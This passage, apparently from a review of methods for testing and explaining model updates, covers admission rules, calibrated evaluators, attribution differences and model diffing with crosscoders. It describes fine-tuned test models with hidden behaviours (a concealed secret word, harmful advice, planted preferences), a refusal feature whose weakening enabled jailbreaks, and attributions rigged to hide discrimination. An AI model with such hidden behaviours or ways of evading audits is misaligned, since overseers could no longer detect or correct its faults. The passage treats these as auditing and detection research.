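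The second condition is a non-regression test, which checks that version B still correctly handles the cases that version A handled correctly. Akhtyamov allows version B to get at most 0.5% of those cases wrong, whatever the type of error.

Suppose the lender tests version B on loans it made under an older, looser policy, so it knows who defaulted. The change is meant to catch more defaulters, and the pool contains 400 of them. Version B would decline 30 defaulters whom version A would approve, but approve 10 whom version A would decline. It therefore catches 20 more of the 400, a gain of 5 percentage points. The variance of the gain is 0.00024, so its standard error is 0.0156 and the lower bound is about 1.9 points. Version B meets the first condition.

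Version A was right about 3,000 borrowers in the whole pool, so version B can get up to 15 of them wrong under the rule. If version B gets 12 wrong (the 10 defaulters above and two good borrowers it would decline), the rate is 0.4% and the software adopts it. If it would decline eight good borrowers, it gets 18 wrong, or 0.6%, and the software rejects it, even though it catches just as many extra defaulters.

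The rule does not account for how many candidate changes are tested. A change with no real effect has roughly a one in 40 chance of meeting the first condition by luck. If the lender's software tries 200 such changes on the same pool, about five will meet it. Those that alter few decisions can easily meet the second condition too.

### Testing the rule in a simulated credit pipeline

Akhtyamov tested the rule on simulated compliance checks for a lender. The software flags a case for an analyst if someone who appears on an official list or in negative press coverage owns at least 25% of a company. Partway through each run, the regulator reinterprets this requirement. It raises the ownership threshold, drops some kinds of match, or requires the lender to multiply stakes along a chain of companies. Under the last of these changes, someone with 60% of a firm that owns half of another counts as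 owning 30% of the second. The existing check then flags too many cases, and the software tries edits until it finds a repair. Akhtyamov ran each of the three reinterpretations at three levels of severity, ten times each.

Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see all the false alarms but few of the cases that should have been flagged. Akhtyamov compared his rule with a cruder check, which adopts any edit that reduces the visible errors in recent cases. He counted a change as harmful if it raised the error rate on the half of the historical cases that neither the rule nor the cruder check had used.

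| | Candidates tested | Adopted | Harmful changes adopted | Runs that missed over 10% of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Visible errors only | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |
| Admission rule with outdated labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |

The cruder check often reduced false alarms because the software stopped flagging cases. When the regulator dropped some kinds of match, at medium severity, the software missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. Its false alarm rate was 2.0%, the same as a perfectly updated version's, so anyone who watched only false alarms would have thought the repair had worked.

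One rejected edit, which made the software ignore matches with official lists, shows why the rule needs its second condition. Among 4,561 cases that deserved no flag, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added four, a gain of 6.2 percentage points that easily met the first condition. But it also reversed 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 decisions that the existing version got right, and nearly all of those 864 were cases the software should flag.

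The bottom row of the table shows the results with out-of-date test answers. Akhtyamov left the historical cases labelled under the old interpretation, and the rule rejected every candidate, including the exactly correct one all 470 times the software proposed it. A correct repair only creates errors when it is scored against the old answers. Someone therefore has to write the new interpretation as a rule and relabel the historical cases with it before testing starts. If they write it incorrectly, the software will find changes that fit the mistake.

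The 0.5% tolerance also kept the software from adopting the correct repair in five of ten runs at the highest severity of the ownership-chain reinterpretation. The simulation randomly flips 2% of outcomes to imitate execution errors. When a repair changes many decisions, enough of these flips look like regressions to exceed the tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, the software adopted the correct repair in all ten runs and still adopted nothing harmful.

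Real language models may need a much looser tolerance. At Argonne, Jiang and colleagues reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, and this altered nine of 171 results in one run and 11 in another. Only two results changed in both runs. If more than about a tenth of the altered results went from right to wrong, the rewording would fail Akhtyamov's limit. Jiang and colleagues use this edit to measure background noise, and they accept a change only if the cases targeted by the change improve and a set of control cases stays stable. They accepted three of 12 real changes to the system that diagnoses the assistant's failures.

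The simulation supports the second condition better than it supports the rule as a whole. It used no language model, either as the agent or to propose edits, and no human reviewers. The list of possible edits always included the correct repair. Akhtyamov concedes that finding no harmful adoptions is a weak result, because he checked the adoptions on cases from the same period with the same labelling rule. The comparison also favours his rule, which had fully labelled history while the cruder check had only recent visible errors. A plain accuracy comparison on the same history might have prevented much of the damage too, but he did not run one.

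### Fresh samples and calibrated evaluators

Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, addresses two weaknesses that Akhtyamov's rule does not resolve, the reuse of test cases and the reliability of the evaluator. The developers freeze the candidate so that nobody can adjust it once testing begins. They then draw an audit sample that they did not use to build it. If they use the audit results to improve the candidate, they must draw another sample to test the revised version.

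Before the audit, the developers also choose a primary objective and a list of protected capabilities. The lower bound on the improvement in the primary objective must exceed a minimum worthwhile gain, not just zero. For each protected capability, the evidence must rule out a loss greater than a stated margin, measured against a fixed reference version instead of the current one. Under Akhtyamov's rule, twelve monthly versions could all pass even if each broke 0.4% of the cases that its predecessor got right, whereas comparison with a fixed reference would reveal the accumulated loss. When the developers replace the reference, they must test the new one against the old and count any loss they permit towards the total.

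Calibration means checking the evaluator against a more trustworthy procedure, such as blinded human scoring, for each candidate. The lender would draw a separate sample of refusal letters and have staff score both versions' letters without knowing which is which. Suppose the language model rates version B's letters 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while staff rate them only 0.02 higher. The model overrates version B by 0.10. Lonkar subtracts this figure along with an allowance for chance in each sample:

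adjusted lower bound = average gain − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − average overrating − √(8 ln(1/*k*) / *m*)

Here *n* and *m* are the sizes of the audit and calibration samples, and *e* and *k* are the permitted probabilities of error. These probabilities shrink with every candidate, so the chance of ever accepting a bad one stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however many the software proposes. With 5,000 letters in each sample, the two allowances for the first candidate are about 0.05 and 0.09, so Version B's real advantage of 0.02 is far too small.

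A candidate that passes must also satisfy fixed constraints, such as limits on which tools it may use. It must then pass a canary stage, in which it handles a small share of real work under close monitoring. Lonkar notes that restoring the old version does not undo what the new one did, so an applicant whom version B refused during this stage would still be without her loan.

The evidence for the framework consists of mathematical proofs and a simplified simulation with invented effects. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten candidate changes each. Harmful candidates lowered true performance by 0.10, and the evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25. The test accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns without calibration and in none with it. When the evaluator overrated candidates by only 0.10, neither version accepted any, so calibration matters only if the bias is large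 enough to make a harmful change look worthwhile.

Calibration also fails if its sample is unrepresentative. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25 in the audit but only 0.05 in the calibration sample, and the calibrated test accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The lender could easily have this problem if staff scored only short, simple letters and the model's bias toward version B occurred mainly in complicated ones.

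The full procedure requires too many cases for most organisations. To be confident of accepting a change that beats its threshold by 0.10, the developers would need 16,913 audit cases and 67,651 calibration cases for each measure, and by the hundredth candidate the total would reach 231,929. These are worst-case figures, and other statistical methods could reduce them, but the lender would not have its staff score 67,651 letters before each update. Freezing the candidate and using fresh cases take much less work and are still worthwhile without the full calibration.

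### Good changes that fail the test

Strict tests also reject sound changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the language model GPT-5.4 mini on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks. The model proposed 288 changes to the prompts and code that direct how it solves the tasks. Each working change then underwent a validation test on 48 tasks. To pass, a change had to add at least 5 percentage points to the overall success rate by solving tasks that the original system failed, and break no more than half of the tasks that the original solved. Both conditions had to hold with high statistical confidence.

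Only two of the 288 candidates passed. Cai and colleagues then ran all the working candidates three times on 56 other tasks, and 95 met a similar target on their average results. One rejected change raised successful runs from 56 to 89 out of 168. In validation, which used 48 tasks, it had solved seven that the original had failed, an estimated gain of 14.6 points. With so few tasks, the lower bound on that gain was 3.8 points, short of the required 5.

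Some of the 93 rejected changes may only have appeared good, because luck affected their average results and the limit on broken tasks was loose. Cai and colleagues applied stricter statistics to the three most promising rejected candidates and confirmed an improvement only in the one that had reached 89 successes. Still, the experiment shows that a cautious test on 48 tasks can reject a large, real improvement.

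Lonkar would record such a result as inconclusive, not as a failure. Version A stays in use either way, but a reviewer should know whether the evidence counted against version B or was insufficient. Collecting enough evidence gets harder as systems improve, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the minimum number of test runs is inversely proportional to the gap between the system's success rate and 100%. That minimum is ten times higher for a system with a success rate of 99% than for one at 90%.

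Testing can take fewer cases if it stops as soon as the evidence is decisive. ZayxShawn's test is like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half each time version B gets a case right that version A gets wrong, and halves each time the reverse happens. The software adopts version B if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If version B is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter when the software stops testing.

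In the runs with a planted harmful instruction, this test adopted only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the keep-if-higher rule. When the available improvement was smaller, it captured 14 points of an 18-point gain. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so it still allows for as many as ten false adoptions among 200 useless changes. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limitation, and tested the method only on edits to the instructions of small models.

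### What passing the tests leaves unknown

Suppose the lender follows the best of this advice and tests version B, the one trained on corrupted payment records. Version B passes on cases from after March, which contain the same error, but fails on older cases, where missed payments did predict default.

A sound version B could also fail on the older cases. If a factory closure has changed which applicants default, those cases no longer represent the people applying now, and the lender would reject a good model for much the same reason that outdated labels made Akhtyamov's rule fail. Testing on both sets of cases wouldn't reliably distinguish the corrupted version from the sound one, because each could pass on recent cases and fail on older ones. A canary stage would distinguish them only once enough borrowers had defaulted.

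Testing groups of applicants separately would reveal some losses that don't appear in the overall figures, but the lender can't test every possible group, and each extra comparison needs more cases. Akhtyamov's simulation contains no information about protected groups.

The risk manager therefore needs some idea of where else to look. An attribution difference would give her a reason to check the payment records and compare results between neighbourhoods, neither of which her test results would have suggested.

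## How can feature attributions show what changed between two versions?

To produce an attribution difference, software has to estimate how much each version relies on each input. It can do this by altering an applicant's details and recording how the score changes, without reading the model's weights.

The simplest method is occlusion. The software replaces one input with a neutral value, the baseline, and records how far the score falls. For feature *j*:

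φ_j(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *j* at its baseline)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's score for applicant *x*. A positive attribution means that the applicant's value raised the score, and a negative one means that it lowered the score. The software does this for both versions and subtracts:

Δφ(*x*) = φ_B(*x*) − φ_A(*x*)

### A change that the score conceals

Suppose the lender's model uses only income, debt and postcode, and gives safer applicants higher scores. The lender standardises the inputs, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Postcode enters as a number, such as the area's past repayment rate. The two versions are:

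version A = 2 × income − debt

version B = 1.5 × income − debt + 0.8 × postcode

For an applicant with income 1, debt 0.5 and postcode 1, and a baseline of 0 for every input, occlusion gives these attributions:

| | Income | Debt | Postcode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Version B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

The attribution difference shows that the small rise of 0.3 combines two larger changes that partly cancel out, including a reliance on postcode that version A did not have. For someone with the same income and debt but a postcode value of −1, the score would fall from 1.5 to 0.2.

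Both versions must use the same baseline. Suppose incomes have risen and the software takes each version's baseline from that version's training data, so the second baseline is 0.2 higher. Even if the formula had not changed, the income attribution would drop from 2 to 1.6, which would look to the risk manager like a change in the model.

Both attributions must also explain the same outcome, which researchers call the reference class. If version A approves an applicant and version B declines her, software that explains each version's own decision will compare reasons for approval with reasons for refusal. Suppose income contributes 2 towards approval in version A and 1.5 in version B. In an explanation of B's refusal, the 1.5 becomes −1.5, so the difference for income comes out as −3.5 instead of −0.5.

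Using one baseline throughout makes the comparison fair, but the result still depends on which baseline is chosen. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. At the lender, the choice could hide the fault, because an input that equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero from both versions. If the baseline for missed payments is zero, the most common value, the comparison will show no difference on that input for any recent applicant whose blank record the software misread as zero. The software should therefore also compare the versions on applicants from before March, whose payment records are correct.

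### Sharing out an interaction

In the example above, the occlusion attributions add up exactly to the change in score because each input contributes separately. Suppose instead that version A gives everyone a score of 0 and version B's score is income × postcode. For an applicant whose inputs are both 1, setting either input to 0 lowers version B's score from 1 to 0, so occlusion attributes 1 to each input. The attributions total 2, although the score rose by only 1 between versions.

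Occlusion can also understate features' contributions. If version B's score were the larger of income and postcode, and both were 1, removing either would leave the score at 1, so occlusion would assign both zero.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, avoid both errors. The software starts with every input at its baseline and switches them to the applicant's real values one at a time, crediting each input with the change it causes. It then averages the credit over every possible order. In the product example, whichever input comes first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each averages one half. The total is 1, as it should be. In general, with *d* features:

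φ_i = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have their real values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. It proved that, for a given way of representing missing inputs, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The first is that the attributions and a starting value add up to the model's score, and the second is that a missing input gets no credit. The third, consistency, compares two models, so it applies directly to updates. If an input contributes at least as much in version B as in version A, whatever the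 other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. Without consistency, an updated model could rely more on postcode while its postcode attribution went down.

Since Shapley values add across models, the attribution differences also have an exact total:

sum of Δφ = change in the applicant's score − change in the baseline score

The last term is easy to overlook. If version B also deducted 0.5 from every applicant's score, no attribution would change, but some applicants would no longer get loans. A justification report should therefore give both versions' baseline scores as well as the attribution differences.

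The number of input combinations needed to calculate attributions exactly doubles with each added input. Five inputs require 32 combinations, and 30 require more than a billion. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. For most other models, the software samples combinations, which adds random error to both versions' attributions and therefore to the difference between them.

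Even an exact calculation depends on the chosen baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the same product of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, each gets half the credit. If the baseline instead has income at 1 and postcode at 0, postcode gets all the credit. Both answers are valid. The first compares the applicant with an average person, and the second with someone who has her income but lives in an average area, which is arguably the better comparison for a risk manager worried about postcodes.

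### Correlated inputs

Income and postcode are usually correlated, so it matters whether the software considers an applicant's income when it fills in a missing postcode. It can ignore her income and use the baseline or other applicants' postcodes, or it can use postcodes typical of people on her income. The second approach, conditional Shapley values, avoids unrealistic combinations but can credit an input that the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an input with a weight of zero gets as much credit as a correlated input that the model does use.

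This would make the lender's comparison less clear. Suppose income and postcode are linearly related with a correlation of 0.6, and debt is independent of both. For the applicant in the first example, conditional Shapley values assign postcode 0.6 in version A, which doesn't use it, and 1.01 in version B. The difference is 0.41, about half the 0.8 that version B actually adds. The income difference also shrinks, from −0.5 to −0.11.

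Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of applying the Shapley formula give very different results, and argue that this makes the claim of a unique solution meaningless. This is a fair criticism of a report that cites SHAP without specifying how the formula was applied. Fixed replacement values are the better choice for a reviewer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, because they give no credit to unused inputs.

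These attributions also have a weakness, because the software must score combinations that rarely occur, such as a very high income in a very poor area, and the model may behave erratically on them. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer exploits this by training a model to discriminate against real applicants but not on artificial combinations, so that the attributions look harmless. There is no reason to expect this from the lender's retraining program, but a reviewer should not treat harmless-looking attributions as proof that nobody has done it deliberately.

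A larger attribution for postcode describes how the model calculates a score. It doesn't mean that living in a particular postcode causes people to default, or that an applicant would benefit by exactly 0.8 from moving.

### Differences that come from elsewhere

An attribution can change when software prepares the data differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared attributions before and after grouping numbers into bands, without retraining the classifier. The predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but the SHAP attribution changed materially in a large majority. If the lender began recording time in the current job as "under two years" or "two to five years", the risk manager might mistake the effect of this formatting for a change in how the model makes predictions.

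Retraining by itself also produces some variation in attributions. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) trained medical models repeatedly and explained each one on the same 200 patients. Models with the same accuracy could have different explanations. For logistic regression, SHAP always gives the same explanation for the same model, so the differences in SHAP attributions came from the models.

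The lender can measure this background variation by retraining version A several times on resampled February data and comparing the copies' attributions. If the copies typically differ by 0.3 on postcode, a difference of 0.8 between the two versions deserves attention, but one of 0.2 does not. Jiang and colleagues took the same precaution when they reworded instructions without changing the meaning.

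### Testing attribution differences on real models

In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) calculated attribution differences for 45 combinations of five kinds of classical model, three changes to each, and three small public datasets (tumour measurements, wine chemistry and images of handwritten digits). They calculated the attributions by occlusion, with the same baseline for both versions and the class that version B predicted as the reference.

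- Rank overlap compares the ten most important features in each version. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share eight features score 8/12, or 0.67.
- Conservation error is the average gap between the sum of the attribution differences and the change in score. In the lender's first example the gap is 0, and in the product example it is 1.
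- Coupling is the correlation, across test cases, between the total size of the attribution differences and the size of the change in score. It ignores whether either went up or down.

Five changes had a rank overlap of 1 and a conservation error of 0. One was a switch to a different method of searching for a case's nearest neighbours, which should find the same neighbours and make the same predictions. This shows that the software doesn't report a difference where there is none, which is a useful but easy check to pass.

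Larger changes gave less tidy results:

| Change | Data | Coupling | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a different kind of boundary | Tumours | 0.998 | 6.6 |
| Random forest with a different rule for choosing features | Digits | 0.997 | 7.5 |
| Random forest with shallower trees | Tumours | 0.94 | 62.3 |
| Ten nearest neighbours instead of five | Digits | 0.28 | 60.9 |

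High coupling shows that attributions change most where scores change most, but not that they account for the change. Suppose the score rises by 1, 2 and 3 for three applicants, and occlusion gives totals of 2, 4 and 6, as it would for a product of two inputs. The correlation is perfect, although every total is twice what it should be. Hemmat and Fatemi present their near-perfect coupling as evidence that attributions explain the change in behaviour, but the conservation errors reported beside it are evidence against this interpretation.

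The conservation error is also hard to interpret. Logistic regression had an average error of 0.53, although its score is a weighted sum and occlusion attributions add up exactly for weighted sums. The error must come from changes in the baseline score, which the measure doesn't subtract. For random forests and nearest-neighbour models, the software converts probabilities to log-odds, which become extreme as a probability approaches 0 or 1. These models often make predictions with complete certainty, so the log-odds scale probably explains part of their very large errors. Hemmat and Fatemi treat the measure as a diagnostic and recommend checking a large error with another attribution method.

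Some of the measures would be useless to the lender. A model with five inputs always has a rank overlap of 1, because both top-ten lists contain all five. In several tests on the wine data, ten features accounted for nearly all of the attribution difference, which is unsurprising because the data has only 13 features.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest thresholds for acting on the results. If coupling exceeds 0.6, the attribution differences are medium or large, and accuracy has improved, they advise proceeding after a short human check. They advise investigating when the differences are medium or large but coupling is low. The lender's corrupted version could easily meet the conditions for proceeding, since its accuracy rose and its scores may well have changed most where its attributions did.

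*Delta-Audit*, a preprint, shows that software can calculate attribution differences for small models with little computation. Its experiments changed the models' settings but not their training data, so they do not test the lender's monthly retraining. No human reviewers took part, so the experiments also do not show whether the results improve anyone's decisions.

### Rules for where the versions disagree

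A risk manager may first want to know whose decisions will change. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaXplainer, a tool designed to answer this. It pools both versions' training data and labels each case by whether the versions make the same decision. It then trains a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the disagreements, and turns each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule.

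In one demonstration, Rida and colleagues retrained a model on synthetic loan applications after artificially raising age, salary and education level in part of the data. DeltaXplainer produced four rules that together covered about 6% of cases. One applied to people with a salary above roughly 171,000, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129. Another applied only to people over 109. Real borrowers cannot be that old, so these rules would give a reviewer good reason to suspect the data, which an accuracy figure would not.

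The tool works well when a change is abrupt and affects a distinct group. On electricity market data with a large artificial shift, it found 82% of the disagreements using seven or eight rules on average, and 86% of the cases it identified were real disagreements. When Rida and colleagues added only slight noise, it found 25% of the disagreements. On the synthetic loan data with slight noise, it produced no rules when each rule had to cover at least 1% of cases. Allowing narrower rules helped little there, and in other tests doing so produced hundreds of rules, too many for anyone to review.

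For the lender, the useful output would be a rule such as "two or more missed payments, and a postcode with a high repayment rate", along with the number of applicants it covers. The tool doesn't separate new approvals from new refusals, so the lender would have to count each itself. The tool would also show the effect of lowering the approval threshold, which doesn't change any attributions. But it can't detect a change in reasoning that hasn't yet altered any decisions.

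### What an applicant would need to change

Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, argue that it is a mistake to look only at cases where two versions disagree, because versions can agree on every test case and still follow different rules, which will produce different decisions later. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an applicant's details that would reverse the decision. They propose using software to find one under each version and comparing the two.

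Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0, and both versions decline an applicant with income −0.5, debt 0.5 and an average postcode. The smallest sufficient changes are:

| | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | +0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Version B | +0.48 | −0.32 | +0.26 |

The comparison shows that a better postcode would now help her. The difference between her attributions would not show this, because her postcode is at the baseline and gets no credit in either version. DeltaXplainer would not report her case either, since both versions decline her.

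Artelt and colleagues tested the method on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applications. They trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or under, then retrained it with older applicants included. Under the new version, asking for a larger loan would have turned some refusals into approvals. A loan officer can see that this is wrong without training in machine learning. They then retrained the model with added examples that penalised this behaviour, which almost eliminated it. The explanation led to a specific repair, but the researchers found the problem themselves and did not test whether a loan officer would.

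They also rank cases by how much the counterfactuals change, so a person can look at the most informative ones first. On artificial data, ten cases out of 200 showed the same pattern as the full set, with less noise. The main difficulty is that the smallest change may be unrealistic. For example, an applicant can't easily raise her area's repayment rate. The smallest change can also be hard to find for complex models.

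### Choosing between them

The three methods would give the lender's risk manager different information about the same version B.

| Method | What she would learn | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution difference | How much more or less each input contributes to an applicant's score | A new threshold or baseline score, and inputs at their baseline |
| DeltaXplainer | Which groups get different decisions, and how large they are | New reasoning behind unchanged decisions, and scattered changes |
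| Counterfactual comparison | What a declined applicant would have to change under each version | How many applicants the update affects |

The rules are the best place for her to start, because they describe the consequences for applicants and how many applicants are affected. The attribution difference can then indicate which inputs drive those changes, and a few counterfactuals can expose reasoning that has not yet affected a decision. This order is a judgment based on what each method can reveal. Neither Rida and colleagues nor Artelt and colleagues tested their explanations on people, so their work does not show whether attributions help people find faults.

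All three methods also depend on inputs that mean something on their own, such as income or postcode. A language model's inputs are fragments of text whose meaning depends on the surrounding words, and the model can give different answers to the same question. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for such models largely an open problem.

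## How can changes inside a language model be described?

Suppose the lender also runs a chat assistant for borrowers. It is built on an open language model, and software fine-tunes it each month on conversations that customers rated highly. One month, many of these conversations come from a sales campaign for payment insurance. Version B starts recommending the insurance to people who asked about something else, but still passes the lender's tests because its answers about repayments remain correct.

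An attribution difference would help much less here than it did with the credit model. Each question contains different tokens (words or pieces of words), so the scores can't be averaged across questions as they could for postcode. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, so a 200-token answer to a 50-token question would produce at least 10,000 attributions. Most importantly, somebody has to choose the questions, and if none of them triggers the sales pitch, there is no changed answer to explain.

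Model diffing compares the internals or outputs of two versions of a neural network to find what training changed, without starting from a list of suspected changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that the method could have flagged OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release.

### Activations and learned features

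A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for that token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it next.

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. Researchers assume instead that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction, meaning a pattern across all the numbers. Models seem to store more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the patterns overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of patterns called features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

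activation ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d* is a feature's direction and *z* is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one token. A researcher or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. To test the label, the researcher steers the model by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes, then checks whether the text changes as expected. If strengthening a supposed "sales talk" feature makes the assistant start selling, the label is probably right.

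### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Software runs the same text through both versions and records their activations at a middle layer. The crosscoder combines each pair of activations into a single set of strengths, keeps only the largest, and tries to rebuild both activations from that set. Every feature has two directions, *d*ᴬ for rebuilding version A's activation and *d*ᴮ for version B's. After training, their lengths show which version uses the feature:

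version B's share = ‖*d*ᴮ‖ / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖)

A share of 0.5 means both versions use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to version B.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of fine-tuning. Their training rewards features that help to rebuild a lot of text, and a new sales habit affects very little of it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between versions, and add a penalty to the training objective:

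penalty = ‖(*b* − *a*) − Σ *z*ᵢ(*d*ᵢᴮ − *d*ᵢᴬ)‖²

Here *a* and *b* are the two versions' activations. The sum covers only the reserved features, so those features have to account for the difference between the versions. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 prompts, half written by each version, so that it contains examples of whatever behaviour changed.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten test models that researchers had trained to have a known behaviour. Two had learned false claims, for example about the right oven temperature for cakes, and six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. One had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to favour cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they examined the three features with the largest version B share. They counted a success if steering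 a feature and reading the passages where it was most active linked it to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A baseline that also sets aside some features as shared succeeded on six, and ordinary crosscoders on four or five.

In the models that gave harmful advice, the method also found a feature that controlled refusals. Strengthening it made a model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made the model comply with jailbreaks. A reviewer who knew only that the training data was about financial advice might not have thought to test how the model handles refusals.

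The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged the features, so their result of ten out of ten is less impressive. In a fairer test, a language model saw only the passages that activated the features most strongly and some steered answers, and had to infer the training's purpose. It usually identified at least the general topic. The crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data by default, although Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

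They checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a model. All the shares fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. But every monthly retraining changes something, so the lender would also need to know how widely the shares spread between two harmless retrainings, just as it did for attributions.

Sometimes version B is a different model, for example when a supplier has replaced its old one. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a crosscoder for this case, with some features reserved for each model. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party narratives. In another comparison, they found a feature they had not known to look for, which controlled refusals on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model refused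 to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These successes came from a long list of features specific to one model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most such features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend crosscoders only as a first screen, followed by steering and separate behavioural tests. The results also vary with the random starting point. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two. In preliminary experiments, the crosscoder method did not always work well for comparing an original model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison that a reviewer of updates usually needs.

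### Reading the average difference

A simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both versions. At a middle layer, they subtract version A's activation from version B's for each of the first five tokens, then average over the passages:

average difference at position *j* = mean of (*b*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)

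Averaging tends to cancel out anything that depends on a particular passage, leaving whatever fine-tuning added everywhere. The software then converts this average into the 20 tokens most strongly associated with it. It also adds a multiple of the average to version B's activations while version B answers everyday prompts. When the researchers did this to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model offered a "cozy cat coffee".

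They tested the method on 33 test models of the same four kinds, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

| Agent's evidence | Prompts it could send to both versions | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
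|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that had the activation differences but could send no prompts did far better than one that could send 50 prompts, though it still missed the details of most models. From a similar result, the lender's reviewer would learn that version B's training had something to do with insurance, but perhaps not that the assistant now recommends insurance without being asked.

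### The objection from narrow training

Minder and colleagues present these results partly as a warning. Their test models learned a single topic from thousands of similar examples, so adding a constant trace of that topic to every activation helped them predict the training text. A real update usually mixes many kinds of data and may leave no such trace, so good results on test models may be weak evidence about real ones.

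Their experiments support this explanation. When they replaced the part of version B's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part of version A's, version B got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of three models, it also got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting.

They then diluted the training by adding varying amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Just one ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The trace may have weakened partly because the models learned less. Llama 3.2 1B lost the trace fastest but also learned the false facts less well, while learning fell less in two other models. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant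 left little or no detectable trace.

The trace of a narrow change can also obscure other changes. When the researchers compared raw language models with versions that had gone through both chat training and narrow fine-tuning, the agent identified the narrow topic about as well as before. A reviewer might therefore see the insurance campaign clearly and miss a broader change made in the same update.

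### Comparing output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, offer a partial reply, from a team that includes Minder and Dumas. Their method ignores activations and compares the two versions' logits, again on ordinary web text. At each position in a passage, the software calculates for every token *v* in the vocabulary:

Δ(*v*) = version B's logit for *v* − version A's logit for *v*

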